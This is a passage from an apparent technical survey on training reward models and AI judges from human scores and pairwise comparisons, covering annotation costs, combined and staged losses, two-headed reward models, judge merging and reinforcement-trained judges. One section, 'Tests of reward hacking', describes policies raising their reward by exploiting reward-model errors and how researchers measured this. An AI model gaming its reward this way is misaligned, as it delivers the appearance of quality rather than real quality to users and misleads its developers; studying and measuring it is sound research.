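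The accuracy gain was also small for the two tasks most like judging a chatbot's answer, at 2 percentage points for taglines and 5 for search results. Neither task has a correct answer, so "errors" here are disagreements between workers.

Fewer errors per label do not settle which format is better, because a comparison contains only one bit of information and a score can contain more. Shah and colleagues therefore ask how accurately the best possible method could recover the true quality of d items from n labels in the worst case. For scores with noise variance σ_c², the mean squared error per item is

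dσ_c²/n

For comparisons with noise variance σ_o², it lies between

0.0008κ × dσ_o²/n and (5/κ²) × dσ_o²/n

Here κ depends on the range of true qualities relative to the noise. Both errors shrink in proportion to d/n, so which format has the smaller error depends on the noise, not on the budget or the number of items. A longer paper from the following year, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), reaches the same conclusion.

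The bounds are too loose to give a usable threshold. Since κ is never more than 0.25, the upper bound guarantees an advantage for comparisons only if their noise variance is at least 80 times lower than that of scores. The practical advice is to run a small pilot in both formats on items with known answers. In the team's data, with five workers per format, comparisons had roughly half the squared error of scores for city distances (0.168 against 0.330), while scores had slightly less error for spelling mistakes (0.350 against 0.358).

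More recent studies suggest that the time saved depends on how much there is to read. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people took 25 seconds to rate an abstract painting and 14 to compare two. For representational paintings, they took 29 and 8 seconds. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight people judge how well captions fitted images. Rating one caption took 10.2 seconds and comparing two took about 9.5, and three of the eight were slower at comparing captions of different images than at rating. Comparing two captions requires twice as much reading, which offsets the easier decision. Responses from a language model are usually much longer than captions, so comparing two from scratch may well take longer than scoring one.

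Minni and colleagues found that raters agreed more when they compared captions than when they scored them. Kappa was 0.69 when the team turned scores into pairs, 0.78 when people directly compared captions of the same image, and 0.85 when they compared captions of different images. The last figure is high partly because those pairs were easy to judge, differing by an average of 2.57 points on a five-point scale.

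The largest advantage for comparisons comes from a study of legal work. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce work at three intended quality levels for 30 legal tasks. Practising lawyers then made 1,539 rubric scorings and 1,530 comparisons. The comparisons took less than half the time, and the ranking they produced had a mean correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, against 0.150 for the rubrics. The difference was smaller for individual judgments, where 66.9% of comparisons and 54.2% of rubric scores favoured the better document. A rubric is a detailed list of criteria and takes longer to apply than one overall score, so the result is more relevant to the ten HelpSteer2 ratings than to a single rating of helpfulness.

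The price of a judgment depends far more on the annotator's expertise than on whether it is a comparison or a score. Yang and colleagues value the lawyers' time at $48,500, or about $16 per judgment, although much of it was unpaid. Bansal and colleagues paid $1,000 for 6,000 crowd-worker judgments, or about 17 cents each.

### Separate datasets on one scale

A developer can avoid new annotation by combining an existing set of scores with an existing set of comparisons. Public examples include Anthropic's HH-RLHF, with more than 160,000 compared pairs, and Open Assistant, with ratings for more than 10,000 conversation trees. But the sets differ in their prompts, response sources and raters, so any conflict between them could come from the raters, the texts or the label format.

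Datasets also vary in quality. In earlier results reported by Wang and colleagues, 70-billion-parameter models trained on HH-RLHF, Open Assistant or the original HelpSteer scored below 60% on RewardBench's hard chat prompts, not far above chance. Training on HelpSteer2 gave scores above 80%. One difference is that HelpSteer had one annotator per response and HelpSteer2 had three to five.

Researchers on image quality have a method for putting both kinds of label on one scale. In *From pairwise comparisons and rating to a unified quality scale*, Pérez-Ortiz, Mikhailiuk and colleagues (2019) treat a rating as the sum of the image's quality, the observer's personal bias and random noise. A comparison depends only on the difference between two qualities, plus noise:

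P(i beats j) = Φ((q_i − q_j)/1.4826)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the constant sets the scale so that when two images differ by one unit, 75% of observers prefer the better one. The method assumes that the ratings are linearly related to this scale, and it finds the quality scores that best fit both the ratings and the comparisons.

People usually compare versions of the same picture, so the comparisons form separate groups, each with its own zero point. Reward models have the same problem when comparisons are made only within prompts, because each prompt's scores can shift by an arbitrary constant. Comparing different pictures would connect the groups but takes a lot of time. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues show that ratings can connect them instead. In their simulations, which use measured times and noise levels, comparisons on average give better estimates than ratings for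 the same amount of work.

Researchers still use the approach for video. *LEHA-CVQAD* (2025) adapts it to the Bradley-Terry model. *Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality* (2020) fits a separate line for each dataset, because studies use different rating scales and their observers vary by different amounts.

This method would be harder to apply to language models. Image data support the straight-line relationship, but a rater who scores a text response may weigh accuracy and style differently from one who compares two. The method also estimates each item's quality from repeated judgments, and few responses get more than five judgments. If two datasets have no responses in common, a reward model trained on both can connect them only by generalising from one set of texts to the other.

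### Pairs made from scores

Pairs derived from scores are free, but they have no order when the two scores are equal, as in 26.8% of pairs in HelpSteer2. Deriving pairs from scores also keeps the order in the 7.4% of pairs where the annotators' averaged preference was zero.

Wang and colleagues started with a reward model trained on their own helpfulness scores. Training it further on pairs made from those scores left its RewardBench accuracy almost unchanged, whereas training it on separately collected comparisons raised accuracy slightly. This suggests that the improvement came from the new judgments and not just from the pairwise loss, though the difference was less than one percentage point.

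A cheaper compromise would be to derive preferences from the scores where they differ and ask annotators to compare responses only where the scores are equal. Based on HelpSteer2's figures, this would cut the number of comparisons by nearly three quarters. But it would miss the pairs where a direct comparison contradicts the scores, and most of the paid comparisons would involve slight preferences, which people repeat least reliably.

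### Labels from an AI teacher

AI labels cost much less than human ones. Bansal and colleagues paid $150 for 24,600 ratings from GPT-3.5, or 0.6 cents each, and $600 for 46,500 comparisons, or 1.3 cents each. Each comparison cost about twice as much as a rating because the team ran every pair in both orders, to catch verdicts that depended on which response came first. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) labelled short comments for hate speech, at 8.3 cents per human label and about 0.1 cents per GPT-5.2 label. Comparing two long responses would cost more per label because it uses more text.

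The price per usable label can be much higher than the price per call. GPT-3.5's comparisons were ties 47% of the time, partly because a verdict that changed with the order of the responses counted as a tie. The Bradley-Terry loss requires a winner, so Bansal and colleagues discarded these pairs, which raises the cost to about 2.4 cents per usable comparison. Human workers produced ties in 31% of comparisons. Ties were more common with scores. GPT-3.5 gave both responses the same score in 57% of pairs, compared with 41% for people.

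Labelling several responses in one call is cheaper, for the same reason that asking one person for both labels is cheaper. *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* (2025) used an open model to judge about 2.6 million search results. Judging them one at a time took 52 hours, while judging them in lists took between 6 and 8 hours. On eight GPUs at the paper's rate of $0.80 per GPU-hour, that is about $333 for single results and $39 to $49 for lists. However, labelling responses together may change the labels. When Bansal and colleagues scored 500 pairs of responses both side by side and separately, the two sets of scores implied different orders for 58% of the pairs. A judge that will later score single responses may therefore learn from scores that depended on another response.

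An AI teacher also passes on its own preferences. Wang and colleagues compared their best model, which learned from human labels, with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, whose training data included GPT-4's judgments. In RewardBench's hard chat section, the two models scored within 2.2 points of each other on the parts where people had chosen the right answers, but the Skywork model scored 11 to 19 points higher on the parts where GPT-4 had chosen them. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Skywork model had learned to predict GPT-4's judgments. They had an interest in explaining away a rival's lead, and the two models differed in other ways, but the results are consistent with their explanation. A developer who buys labels from an AI teacher should test the reward model on labels from people or another independent source.

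## Training a scalar reward model on both kinds of label

A developer can train a scalar reward model on both scores and comparisons in three main ways: by adding the two losses and training one output on the sum, by training on one kind of label and then the other, or by giving the network a separate output for each kind. None of these methods requires both labels for the same response, so the scores and comparisons can come from unrelated datasets.

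### One output and a weighted sum

The weighted sum is the oldest of these methods. Its loss is

L = (1 − α) × average of (r − s)² + α × average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The first average is over the scored responses, and the second is over the compared pairs. The weight α ranges from 0 (pure regression) to 1 (pure Bradley-Terry training).

Sculley (2010), in *Combined regression and ranking*, proposed this kind of sum for tasks such as predicting clicks on online ads. An advertising system has to rank ads correctly to decide which to show, and estimate click probabilities accurately to set prices. Sculley found that the combined model often ranked as well as a ranking-only model and predicted as well as a regression-only one. When clicks were rare, adding the ranking loss could improve the predicted probabilities.

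*sofia-ml* is a software package that includes Sculley's method. At each step it picks either a pair or a single example, by default with equal probability, and updates the model on that alone. Over many steps this has roughly the effect of a weighted sum with α = 0.5, though the package never computes the sum.

With a single output, only the regression loss affects a prompt's average reward, but both losses affect the gap between responses, and the two losses can be lowest at different gaps. In the first section's example, the rater prefers A and scores the responses 2 and 1. The regression loss is lowest at a gap of 1, while the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the gap widens. The combined loss is lowest at rewards of 2.20 for A and 0.80 for B when α = 0.5, and at 2.72 and 0.28 when α = 0.9. The average stays at 1.5 in both cases. Even lightly weighted scores therefore fix the average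 reward, but the model exaggerates the differences between responses.

*Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* (Bai, Jagerman and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar conflict in search engines. Suppose users click one result 80% of the time and another 40%. The regression loss for clicks is lowest when the model's outputs equal the log-odds, 1.39 and −0.41, which are 1.79 apart. The usual ranking loss is lowest when the outputs differ by the log of the ratio of the click rates, which is log 2, or 0.69. Bai and colleagues remove the conflict by applying the ranking loss to the predicted probabilities instead of the raw outputs, so that predictions of 80% and 40% minimise both losses. Google has deployed the method in YouTube's search.

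A reward model could use a similar fix, multiplying the gap inside the Bradley-Terry loss by a constant. If people prefer the higher-scored answer 95% of the time when the scores differ by one point, a constant of 2.94 makes both losses reach their minimum at a gap of 1, because σ(2.94) = 0.95. One constant won't fit every gap exactly, but it removes most of the exaggeration.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) starts from a more general model, which treats a response's quality as a probability distribution instead of a single number. The paper proves that the Bradley-Terry model is a special case under certain assumptions about the distributions. In principle, such a model could learn from both kinds of label without conflicting targets. Suppose it gives response A a 60% chance of deserving a 3 and a 40% chance of deserving a 2, and gives response B a 100% chance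 of deserving a 2. These distributions give both the probability of each score for A and the probability that A is strictly better than B, which is 60%.

### Using the strength of a preference

The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss ignores how strongly the rater preferred the winner. HelpSteer2-Preference records this as a strength m from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better), and Wang and colleagues compared three losses on it. With g for the predicted gap, r_chosen − r_rejected, they are:

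Regular: −log σ(g)

Margin: −log σ(g − m)

Scaled: −m × log σ(g)

The margin loss comes from Meta's work on Llama 2, and Wang and colleagues introduced the scaled loss. Scaling a pair's loss by a whole-number strength m has the same effect on the total loss as repeating the pair m times, so a "much better" pair counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one.

| Predicted gap | Labelled strength | Regular | Margin | Scaled |
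|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.049 | 0.693 | 0.146 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.693 | 0.313 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.313 | 2.127 | 0.940 |
| −1 | 3 | 1.313 | 4.018 | 3.940 |
| −3 | 3 | 3.049 | 6.002 | 9.146 |

In the third row, the model ranks the pair correctly but underestimates a strong preference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the high margin loss here, 2.127, could push the model away from a correct prediction. For a single pair this can't happen, because all three losses fall as the gap widens in the right direction. The slopes, which determine how hard each loss pushes, also differ less than the losses themselves. Here they are 0.27 for the regular loss, 0.88 for the margin loss and 0.81 for the scaled loss.

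The larger difference is in how much weight each loss gives to right and wrong predictions. When the model already has a gap of 3 on a strong preference, the margin loss has a slope of 0.50 and the scaled loss has a slope of 0.14. When the model has the order badly wrong, at a gap of −3, the slopes are 1.00 and 2.86. The scaled loss therefore concentrates training on strong preferences that the model gets wrong. Wang and colleagues also expect labelling errors to affect the scaled loss less, since raters make more errors when the preference is slight.

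### Scores first, then comparisons

In staged training, the developer trains a regression model on the scores, then continues training the same network and output on comparisons with a Bradley-Terry loss. Wang and colleagues tested this in 2024 with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They made two passes over the scores, then one pass over 6,766 training pairs in batches of 128, or about 53 updates. More than one pass over the pairs made the model overfit.

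| Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Scores only, all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Scores only, helpfulness | 93.0 |
| Comparisons only, regular loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons only, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons only, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness scores, then comparisons, regular loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness scores, then comparisons, margin loss | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness scores, then comparisons, scaled loss | 93.7 |
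| Helpfulness scores, then pairs made from scores, scaled loss | 92.9 |
| Comparisons with scaled loss, then helpfulness scores | 92.2 |
| Helpfulness scores, then comparisons with scaled loss, weights extrapolated | 94.1 |

The last row was the highest score on the RewardBench leaderboard on 1 October 2024. It used a method called ExPO, which extends the change that the second stage made to the network's weights:

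new weights = regression weights + 1.52 × (Bradley-Terry weights − regression weights)

A factor of 1 would leave the second-stage model unchanged. The method needs no further training, but it requires a search for the factor.

Training on scores alone and training on comparisons alone gave nearly the same result, 93.0 and 92.7, once the loss used the strength of the preferences. Adding the comparisons as a second stage improved on the initial regression model only with the scaled loss, not with the regular or margin loss.

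These differences are all small. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs. If every pair counted equally, the 0.7-point gap between regression alone and the best two-stage model without extrapolation would be about 21 pairs, and the further 0.4 points from extrapolation would be about 12. The sampling error of a single score is roughly half a point, though comparisons between two models tested on the same pairs can be somewhat more precise. Wang and colleagues also report no repeated runs with different random seeds, which would show how much the scores vary by chance.

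The differences between methods are harder to trust because the team reported each method's highest RewardBench score across three learning rates and up to four checkpoints per run. A method could gain a few tenths of a point this way by luck. The extrapolated model had a further advantage because the team chose its factor, 1.52, from 28 candidates, apparently also using RewardBench.

Some training prompts also overlapped with test prompts. After submitting the paper, the team learned that 42 training prompts shared at least seven consecutive words with a RewardBench prompt, often only because both used a common template. Retraining without those prompts lowered the score from 93.7 to 93.3. A fair comparison would require the same correction for the regression-only model.

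Cleaning the labels had a larger effect than adding the second stage. When the team kept the tasks on which annotators strongly disagreed, the two-stage score fell from 93.7 to 92.7. Averaging all the annotations instead of the three closest lowered it further to 92.3, below the score for regression alone.

The order of the stages probably matters because of the scale of the rewards. A regression model already gives rewards between about 0 and 4, which is a reasonable starting point for the Bradley-Terry loss, since that loss depends only on the differences between rewards. A Bradley-Terry model's rewards can lie far outside that range, so the regression stage begins with very large errors, and many of its updates may go toward correcting the overall level of the rewards. Subtracting a constant from the rewards and rescaling them before the second stage would avoid much of this, but the paper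 doesn't report testing it.

Training in stages does not preserve calibration, because nothing in the second stage keeps the rewards on the rating scale. Wang and colleagues recommend the regression model for filtering data by an absolute threshold and the Bradley-Terry model for RLHF. A developer who wants one output for both purposes would have to keep some regression loss in the second stage, which would then minimize a weighted sum of the two losses again.

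### Order first, then the scale

Another staged approach first learns the order, then converts the outputs to the right scale without changing that order. *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* (2012) trains a model with a ranking loss and then applies isotonic regression, which finds the never-decreasing function that best maps the model's outputs to the labels. *CAIRO* (2026) applies the same idea to general regression with neural networks. It matches the best tree-based methods on standard tabular datasets and clearly outperforms ordinary regression losses when the noise is heavy-tailed or varies between examples.

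This works less well for reward models trained on comparisons within prompts, because one function applied to all rewards cannot remove a constant that differs between prompts. Suppose two answers to different prompts both deserve a 3, but one gets a reward of 5 and the other gets −2. If an answer that deserves a 1 gets a reward of 2, no increasing function can map all three rewards to the right scores. The first stage would need comparisons across prompts, or some scores, to make the rewards consistent.

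A developer can also keep the two models separate. Hallman's *Improving Pointwise Predictions with a Pairwise Ranker* describes a system at eBay that ranks advertisements with a small logistic regression model, which takes as inputs the score from a pointwise model and the item's rank according to a pairwise model. Using the rank discards the pairwise model's raw scores, which have no meaning individually. In live use, the system raised the click-through rate without reducing advertising revenue.

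### Two outputs on a shared network

SMORM avoids having two losses compete for one number. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026. The network turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers f, its features. One output layer, or head, turns the features into a single reward, and a second head turns them into one score for each attribute, such as helpfulness or verbosity. The loss is

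L = −log σ(w_S·f(chosen) − w_S·f(rejected)) + ‖w_M·f(response) − ratings‖²

Here w_S holds the weights of the single-reward (Bradley-Terry) head and w_M those of the attribute head. The first term uses the comparisons and the second the ratings, and both train the shared network. After training, a developer can use the single-reward head, the average of the attribute scores, or the average of both heads. The single-reward head has no fixed scale, so the head whose scores vary more will dominate the average of both.

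Zhang and colleagues prove two theorems about this design. The first relates the average attribute score r_m to the single reward r_s:

r_m ≥ c × r_s − ε

The constants c and ε are the same for every response. The theorem assumes that the features are bounded and vary in every direction, that the attribute ratings taken together correlate positively with the direction separating chosen from rejected responses, and that both heads have reached their optimum. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a high reward from the single head guarantees decent attribute scores. They use this to explain why policies trained on the single head did about as well as those trained on both.

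This guarantee is weak. With c = 1 and ε = 2, single rewards of 3 and 2 guarantee only that the attribute averages are at least 1 and 0, so the actual averages could be 1 and 4, in the opposite order. ε also grows when the features barely vary in some direction, which is common in large networks. And the proof treats the features as fixed and optimises each head separately, so the bound would also hold for two heads fitted independently to a frozen network, and it doesn't show that joint training helps.

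The second theorem states that, with enough data, training both heads together gives each a lower mean squared error than training it alone. The argument uses Fisher information, which measures how precisely data determine a model's parameters. Ratings and comparisons both carry information about the shared parameters, so adding one to the other can only increase the total. The result holds only if one setting of the shared network is right for both kinds of label and training finds it. A small network that must divide its capacity between two tasks may not meet these conditions. The theorem also compares training with and without the extra labels, so it doesn't show that adding a rating helps more than adding another comparison.

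A lemma shows that when the squared errors of two rewards are small, the error in the predicted probability that one response wins is also small, because the sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4. The reverse is not true, because two rewards can differ by the right amount and still both be far from their labels.

### SMORM's benchmark results

Zhang and colleagues trained two small models, gemma-2B and Mistral-7B, each on two combinations of data. The smaller combination had 40,000 comparisons from the Unified-Feedback collection and about 20,000 human-rated responses from HelpSteer2. The larger had 400,000 comparisons and 240,000 responses that GPT-4 had rated. The table gives RewardBench averages for each head trained alone and jointly.

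| Base model | Comparisons | Single head, alone | Single head, joint | Attribute head, alone | Attribute head, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2B | 40,000 | 64.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| gemma-2B | 400,000 | 68.2 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 40,000 | 68.5 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 79.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 400,000 | 76.3 | 79.8 | 76.3 | 80.7 |

These gains are much larger than those from staging, but the models also started much lower. The advantage is smaller against GRM, a stronger baseline that trains on comparisons and adds a text-generation loss to preserve the network's language ability. GRM scored 0.3 to 1.5 points below SMORM's single head in all four settings.

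Some improvement from joint training is expected because the model sees more labels than either head would alone. However, adding ratings seems to help more than adding comparisons from the original source. Mistral-7B scored 77.8 when trained on 40,000 comparisons plus the HelpSteer2 ratings, and 76.3 when trained on 400,000 comparisons alone. For gemma-2B, the scores were 71.0 and 68.2. HelpSteer2 is an unusually careful dataset, so the advantage could come from the quality of its labels rather than their format. Converting its ratings to pairs and adding them to the other comparisons would separate the two explanations.

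The closest test in the paper used Llama-3.2-3B, with comparisons derived from the ratings. Joint training raised the attribute head's score from 51.3 to 56.8 with HelpSteer2 and from 50.0 to 56.3 with the GPT-4 ratings. All four scores are close to chance, so these models had learned very little, and the result may not carry over to better models. Wang and colleagues saw no gain from pairs converted from ratings with a 70-billion-parameter model.

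In the Mistral-7B run with the smaller dataset, nearly all of the attribute head's gain came from two of RewardBench's four sections. The ordinary chat score rose from 71.8 to 94.4 and the safety score from 54.3 to 83.6, while the hard chat and reasoning scores each rose by 1.7 points.

Averaging the attribute scores was probably part of the baseline's problem. The average gives verbosity and complexity as much weight as correctness, although a longer answer isn't necessarily better. On RM-Bench pairs whose responses share a style, the baseline's predicted differences in complexity had a variance of 1.29, compared with 0.83 for helpfulness. After joint training, the variances fell to 0.11 for complexity and 0.62 for helpfulness, so complexity added much less noise to the average. RewardBench doesn't test whether the complexity scores still match human ratings of complexity.

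In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a small additional network on the comparisons to weight the attributes for each input. With the same base model and the same two datasets, this version of SMORM scored 89.0, compared with 79.9 for the plain average.

The paper's claim that a 7-billion-parameter model outperforms a 70-billion-parameter one is based on this score of 89.0. The larger model, an earlier one from NVIDIA trained on the same HelpSteer2 ratings, scored 88.8. The 0.2-point difference is too small to show that either is better, and the smaller model was also trained on 40,000 comparisons. Wang and colleagues' later 70-billion-parameter regression model, trained on the same ratings but from a newer base model, scored 92.4 with all five attributes. The fairer conclusion is that joint training helped a small model match one older model ten times its size.

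### Tests of reward hacking

Reward hacking happens when a policy raises its reward by exploiting the reward model's errors. To measure it, Zhang and colleagues trained gemma-2B policies against each reward model and scored the answers with a separate "gold" model, a 7-billion-parameter preference model that stood in for human judges. If the reward keeps rising while the gold score falls, the policy is exploiting errors. They did not penalize policies for moving away from the starting policy, which makes this a severe test. They also ran best-of-N with up to 405 answers per prompt.

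When the prompts came from the same source as the reward model's training data, the gold scores of policies trained against the ordinary Bradley-Terry model rose slowly and then fell. The scores of policies trained against GRM rose quickly and then also fell, while those of policies trained against SMORM kept rising.

A second test used prompts from a different source than the comparisons. For gemma-2B, the ratings covered only responses that were also in the comparison data, so SMORM had extra labels but no extra text. SMORM again had the best gold scores in both reinforcement learning and best-of-N. Averaging two separately trained models, one for comparisons and one for ratings, also worked well in reinforcement learning, but in best-of-N it did worse than the comparison model alone because the rating model was weak. With reward models based on Mistral-7B, the baselines showed no clear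 reward hacking in this test, but SMORM still did better.

The gold model is itself a reward model trained on preferences, so it may share some errors with the models it is used to test. GPT-4o also compared the policies' answers on 500 prompts. With the smaller training data, it chose the SMORM policy's answer over that of the ordinary Bradley-Terry model's policy in 75.7% of cases, and over that of GRM's policy in 69.5%.

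The paper's explanation of these results is less well supported. The paper reports that the policy trained against the ordinary model improved only in complexity and verbosity, while the policy trained against SMORM improved in all five attributes. But the attribute scores came from SMORM's own attribute head, which shares a network with the reward that the SMORM policy was trained to raise.

### Choosing the weights and the mix of data

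The raw sizes of the two losses are a poor basis for choosing their weights. The Bradley-Terry loss starts at 0.693 if both responses get the same reward. The regression loss is a squared error, so it depends on the rating scale, and changing the scale from 0–4 to 0–100 multiplies the loss by 625. If an untrained model returns 0 for a response rated 3, the slope of the squared error has magnitude 6, while that of the Bradley-Terry loss cannot exceed 1. With equal weights, the scores would dominate the first updates.

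A simple remedy is to subtract the mean from every score and divide by the standard deviation. A model that always predicts the average then has a regression loss of 1, whatever the original scale, so the loss is easy to interpret.

The balance between the two losses also changes during training. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains, the Bradley-Terry gradient has a factor of 1 − σ(gap), which approaches 0 as the model grows confident. The factor is 0.5 at a gap of 0, 0.27 at a gap of 1 and 0.02 at a gap of 4. The regression loss has no such factor, so its gradient persists wherever the prediction differs from the label, even if the difference is only noise. A small Bradley-Terry gradient late in training may therefore mean that the model has learned the comparisons, not that the scores have dominated training.

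Held-out data give a better test. The developer trains one model on each loss alone and compares the combined model with both, using pairs and scores that were not used to train any of the three.

| Result on held-out data | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Standardised regression loss near 1, good accuracy on pairs | The comparisons are drowning the scores |
| Rewards drift far outside the rating scale (one output) | The regression weight is too low |
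| Accuracy on pairs no better than with regression alone | The scores are drowning the comparisons, or the comparisons add nothing new |
| Both results worse than with the single losses | The labels conflict, or the network is too small for both tasks |

For SMORM, the weight on the rating loss seems to matter little within a wide range. Zhang and colleagues weighted both losses equally by default, then tried weights of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 on the ratings. At 0.1 and 1, both heads beat baselines trained alone. The attribute head did slightly worse than its baseline at 0.01, and the single head did slightly worse than its baseline at 10. The test covered only one pair of datasets, and a model with a single output may be more sensitive to a poor weight than one with two heads. A developer could start with weights of 0.1, 1 and 10 and search more finely only if the results differ.

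The mix of data also affects how much weight each loss gets. If 80% of the updates use pairs and 20% use scores, the effect is roughly that of α = 0.8, so a developer who changes the mix without adjusting the weights also changes the balance between the losses. Putting both kinds of label in every batch and averaging each loss separately lets the developer set the mix and the weights independently, and makes the updates less erratic.

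The mix also determines how often the model trains on each example. With 400,000 pairs and 20,000 rated responses, if equal numbers of each are drawn, the model goes through the ratings 20 times for every pass through the pairs and may start to memorise them. Drawing them in proportion to their numbers avoids this repetition, but then only about one example in 21 is a rating. A higher weight on the regression loss can then restore the balance, as long as each batch is large enough to contain several ratings.

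## Training a generative judge to score and to compare

A scalar reward model reads one response at a time whether it learns from scores or comparisons, so only the loss differs. A generative judge reads one response to score and two to compare, so scoring and comparing are separate tasks. Developers have found several ways to teach one judge both.

### Merging two trained judges

For *Prometheus 2*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) trained one judge to score and another to compare, then combined the two networks into one. They started with an existing dataset of 20,000 instructions. Each instruction has five responses, one for every score from 1 to 5, and each response has a written evaluation. Pairing the responses gives ten pairs per instruction, or 200,000 in all. The winner of each pair is the response with the higher existing score, so choosing winners required no new judgments. For each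 pair, GPT-4 wrote a new explanation of what the two responses have in common and how they differ.

The simplest way to merge two networks is to average each pair of corresponding weights:

merged weights = α × scoring judge + (1 − α) × comparing judge

The released models use a variant called DARE-Linear. Before merging the two judges, it drops a random part of the changes that training made to each judge's weights and scales up the rest. Both judges must start from the same base model, or their weights will not correspond.

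Kim and colleagues compared merging with joint training, which trains one model on both datasets at once. The table gives results for two base models, Mistral-7B and the larger Mixtral-8x7B. The scoring columns show the average correlation with GPT-4's scores on three benchmarks, and the comparing columns show the average percentage agreement with human choices on three others.

| Training | Scoring, 7B | Comparing, 7B | Scoring, 8x7B | Comparing, 8x7B |
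|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.417 | 64.1 | 0.541 | 74.6 |
| Scores only | 0.539 | 64.8 | 0.625 | 64.4 |
| Comparisons only | – | 72.6 | – | 75.4 |
| Both, jointly | 0.485 | 73.1 | 0.595 | 75.3 |
| Separately, then merged | 0.624 | 73.5 | 0.670 | 79.2 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that joint training often makes a judge worse than training on one format. Their averages support this for scoring, where the correlation fell by 0.054 and 0.030, but in comparing, the jointly trained judges were within half a point of those trained only to compare. The mix of data may partly explain the drop in scoring. The joint training set has two pairs for every scored response, so the comparisons could have outweighed the scores, as they can in a scalar model with a poorly chosen weight.

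Merging gave the best average in every column, although some of the gains are uncertain. With the 7B model, merging improved comparing by an average of only 0.4 points over joint training, and the merged judge did 5.4 points worse on one benchmark and 5.3 points better on another. The 7B scoring average of 0.624 may be slightly too high, because it includes a correlation of 0.659 on the FLASK benchmark, for which another table in the paper gives 0.617. The lower figure would reduce the average to 0.610, still well above the 0.539 from training on scores alone. The team also picked the best of six merging methods, DARE-Linear, and compared it with a single recipe for joint training, which gives merging an advantage.

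The GPT-4 version that supplied the reference scores also wrote the explanations from which the comparing judge learned, so merging could raise the correlation partly by making the scoring judge resemble that version of GPT-4. FLASK also has human scores, with which the merged judges correlate at 0.545 and 0.555, compared with 0.377 and 0.420 for the untrained base models. This confirms that the merged judges learned something people would recognise as quality. But the comparison with human scores leaves out the jointly trained judges, so it can't show whether merging is better than joint training by human standards.

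### How far each task helped the other

Averaging several copies of a network can improve it even if all the copies learned the same task. To test whether this explained the gains, Kim and colleagues merged two scoring judges trained with different random seeds, and did the same with two comparing judges. The scoring correlation fell from 0.539 to 0.517, and the comparing accuracy fell from 72.6% to 72.2%, so the benefit seems to depend on combining different formats.

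Kim and colleagues also varied α, the scoring judge's weight in the plain average. Scoring was best at α = 0.5, and comparing was best at α = 0.3, with 70% of the weight on the comparing judge. They take this as a sign that learning to compare helps scoring more than learning to score helps comparing.

The size of the gains supports that reading for the small model but hardly for the large one. With correlations multiplied by 100 to put them on a similar scale, merging improved the 7B model's scoring by 8.5 points over the scores-only judge and its comparing by 0.9 points over the comparisons-only judge. For Mixtral-8x7B, the gains were 4.5 points in scoring and 3.8 in comparing.

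It is not obvious why comparisons derived from scores improve scoring. The scores already determined the winner of each pair, so the gain must come from something else, such as GPT-4's new explanations or practice in comparing two responses. Kim and colleagues didn't separate these effects, and they call the success of merging hard to explain. They tentatively suggest that the two tasks are similar enough for one network to do both but different enough to interfere with each other during joint training.

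With merging, a developer can try many values of α without retraining, whereas joint training needs a new run for every change in the balance of the data.

### J1 and its rewards

Kim and colleagues' judges learned by imitating written evaluations, so someone had to produce evaluations in both formats. Reinforcement learning requires only a rule that checks the judge's verdict. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained judges with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, on 22,000 pairs that no person or AI judge had to compare.

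The pairs were built so that the better response was known in advance. About 17,000 prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For each, a language model slightly altered the user's request and wrote a good answer to the altered version. That answer served as the worse response to the original request. The other 5,000 prompts were maths problems, and the worse response to each reached a wrong result.

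The basic reward is 1 if the judge picks the better response and 0 otherwise. Judges that compare responses often have a position bias: their verdict changes when the two responses swap places. The team therefore put both orders of every pair into the same training batch and tested a stricter reward that is 1 only if the judge is right in both orders. A judge that always chose the first response would get the basic reward half the time but never the stricter one.

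The same pairs can train five versions of the judge:

| Version | What it reads | What it gives | When it earns 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, verdict | Both responses | A winner | The winner is right |
| Pairwise, scores | Both responses | Two scores from 0 to 10 | The better response has the higher score |
| Pairwise, scores and verdict | Both responses | Two scores and a winner | The winner is right, whatever the scores |
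| Pointwise | One response | One score from 0 to 10 | Separate scores for the two responses are in the right order |
| Multitask | Both responses, or one | Two scores, or one | As for the pairwise-scores and pointwise versions |

None of them needs a score label. The pointwise version splits each pair into two inputs, so the judge scores each response without seeing the other. The rule then checks whether the better response got the higher score. PaTaRM also learns to score from comparisons alone, though with a more complex reward.

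Among the pairwise versions, the type of output made little difference. The 8-billion-parameter judges were right on 59.2% of about 12,700 pairs from PPE Correctness when they gave a verdict, 59.7% when they gave scores and 59.3% when they gave both. The version with both outputs did clearly worse only on a test of detailed instructions, where it got 41.0% right against 48.3% for the verdict-only version, a difference of about 15 of the test's 205 pairs.

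### Scoring alone or side by side

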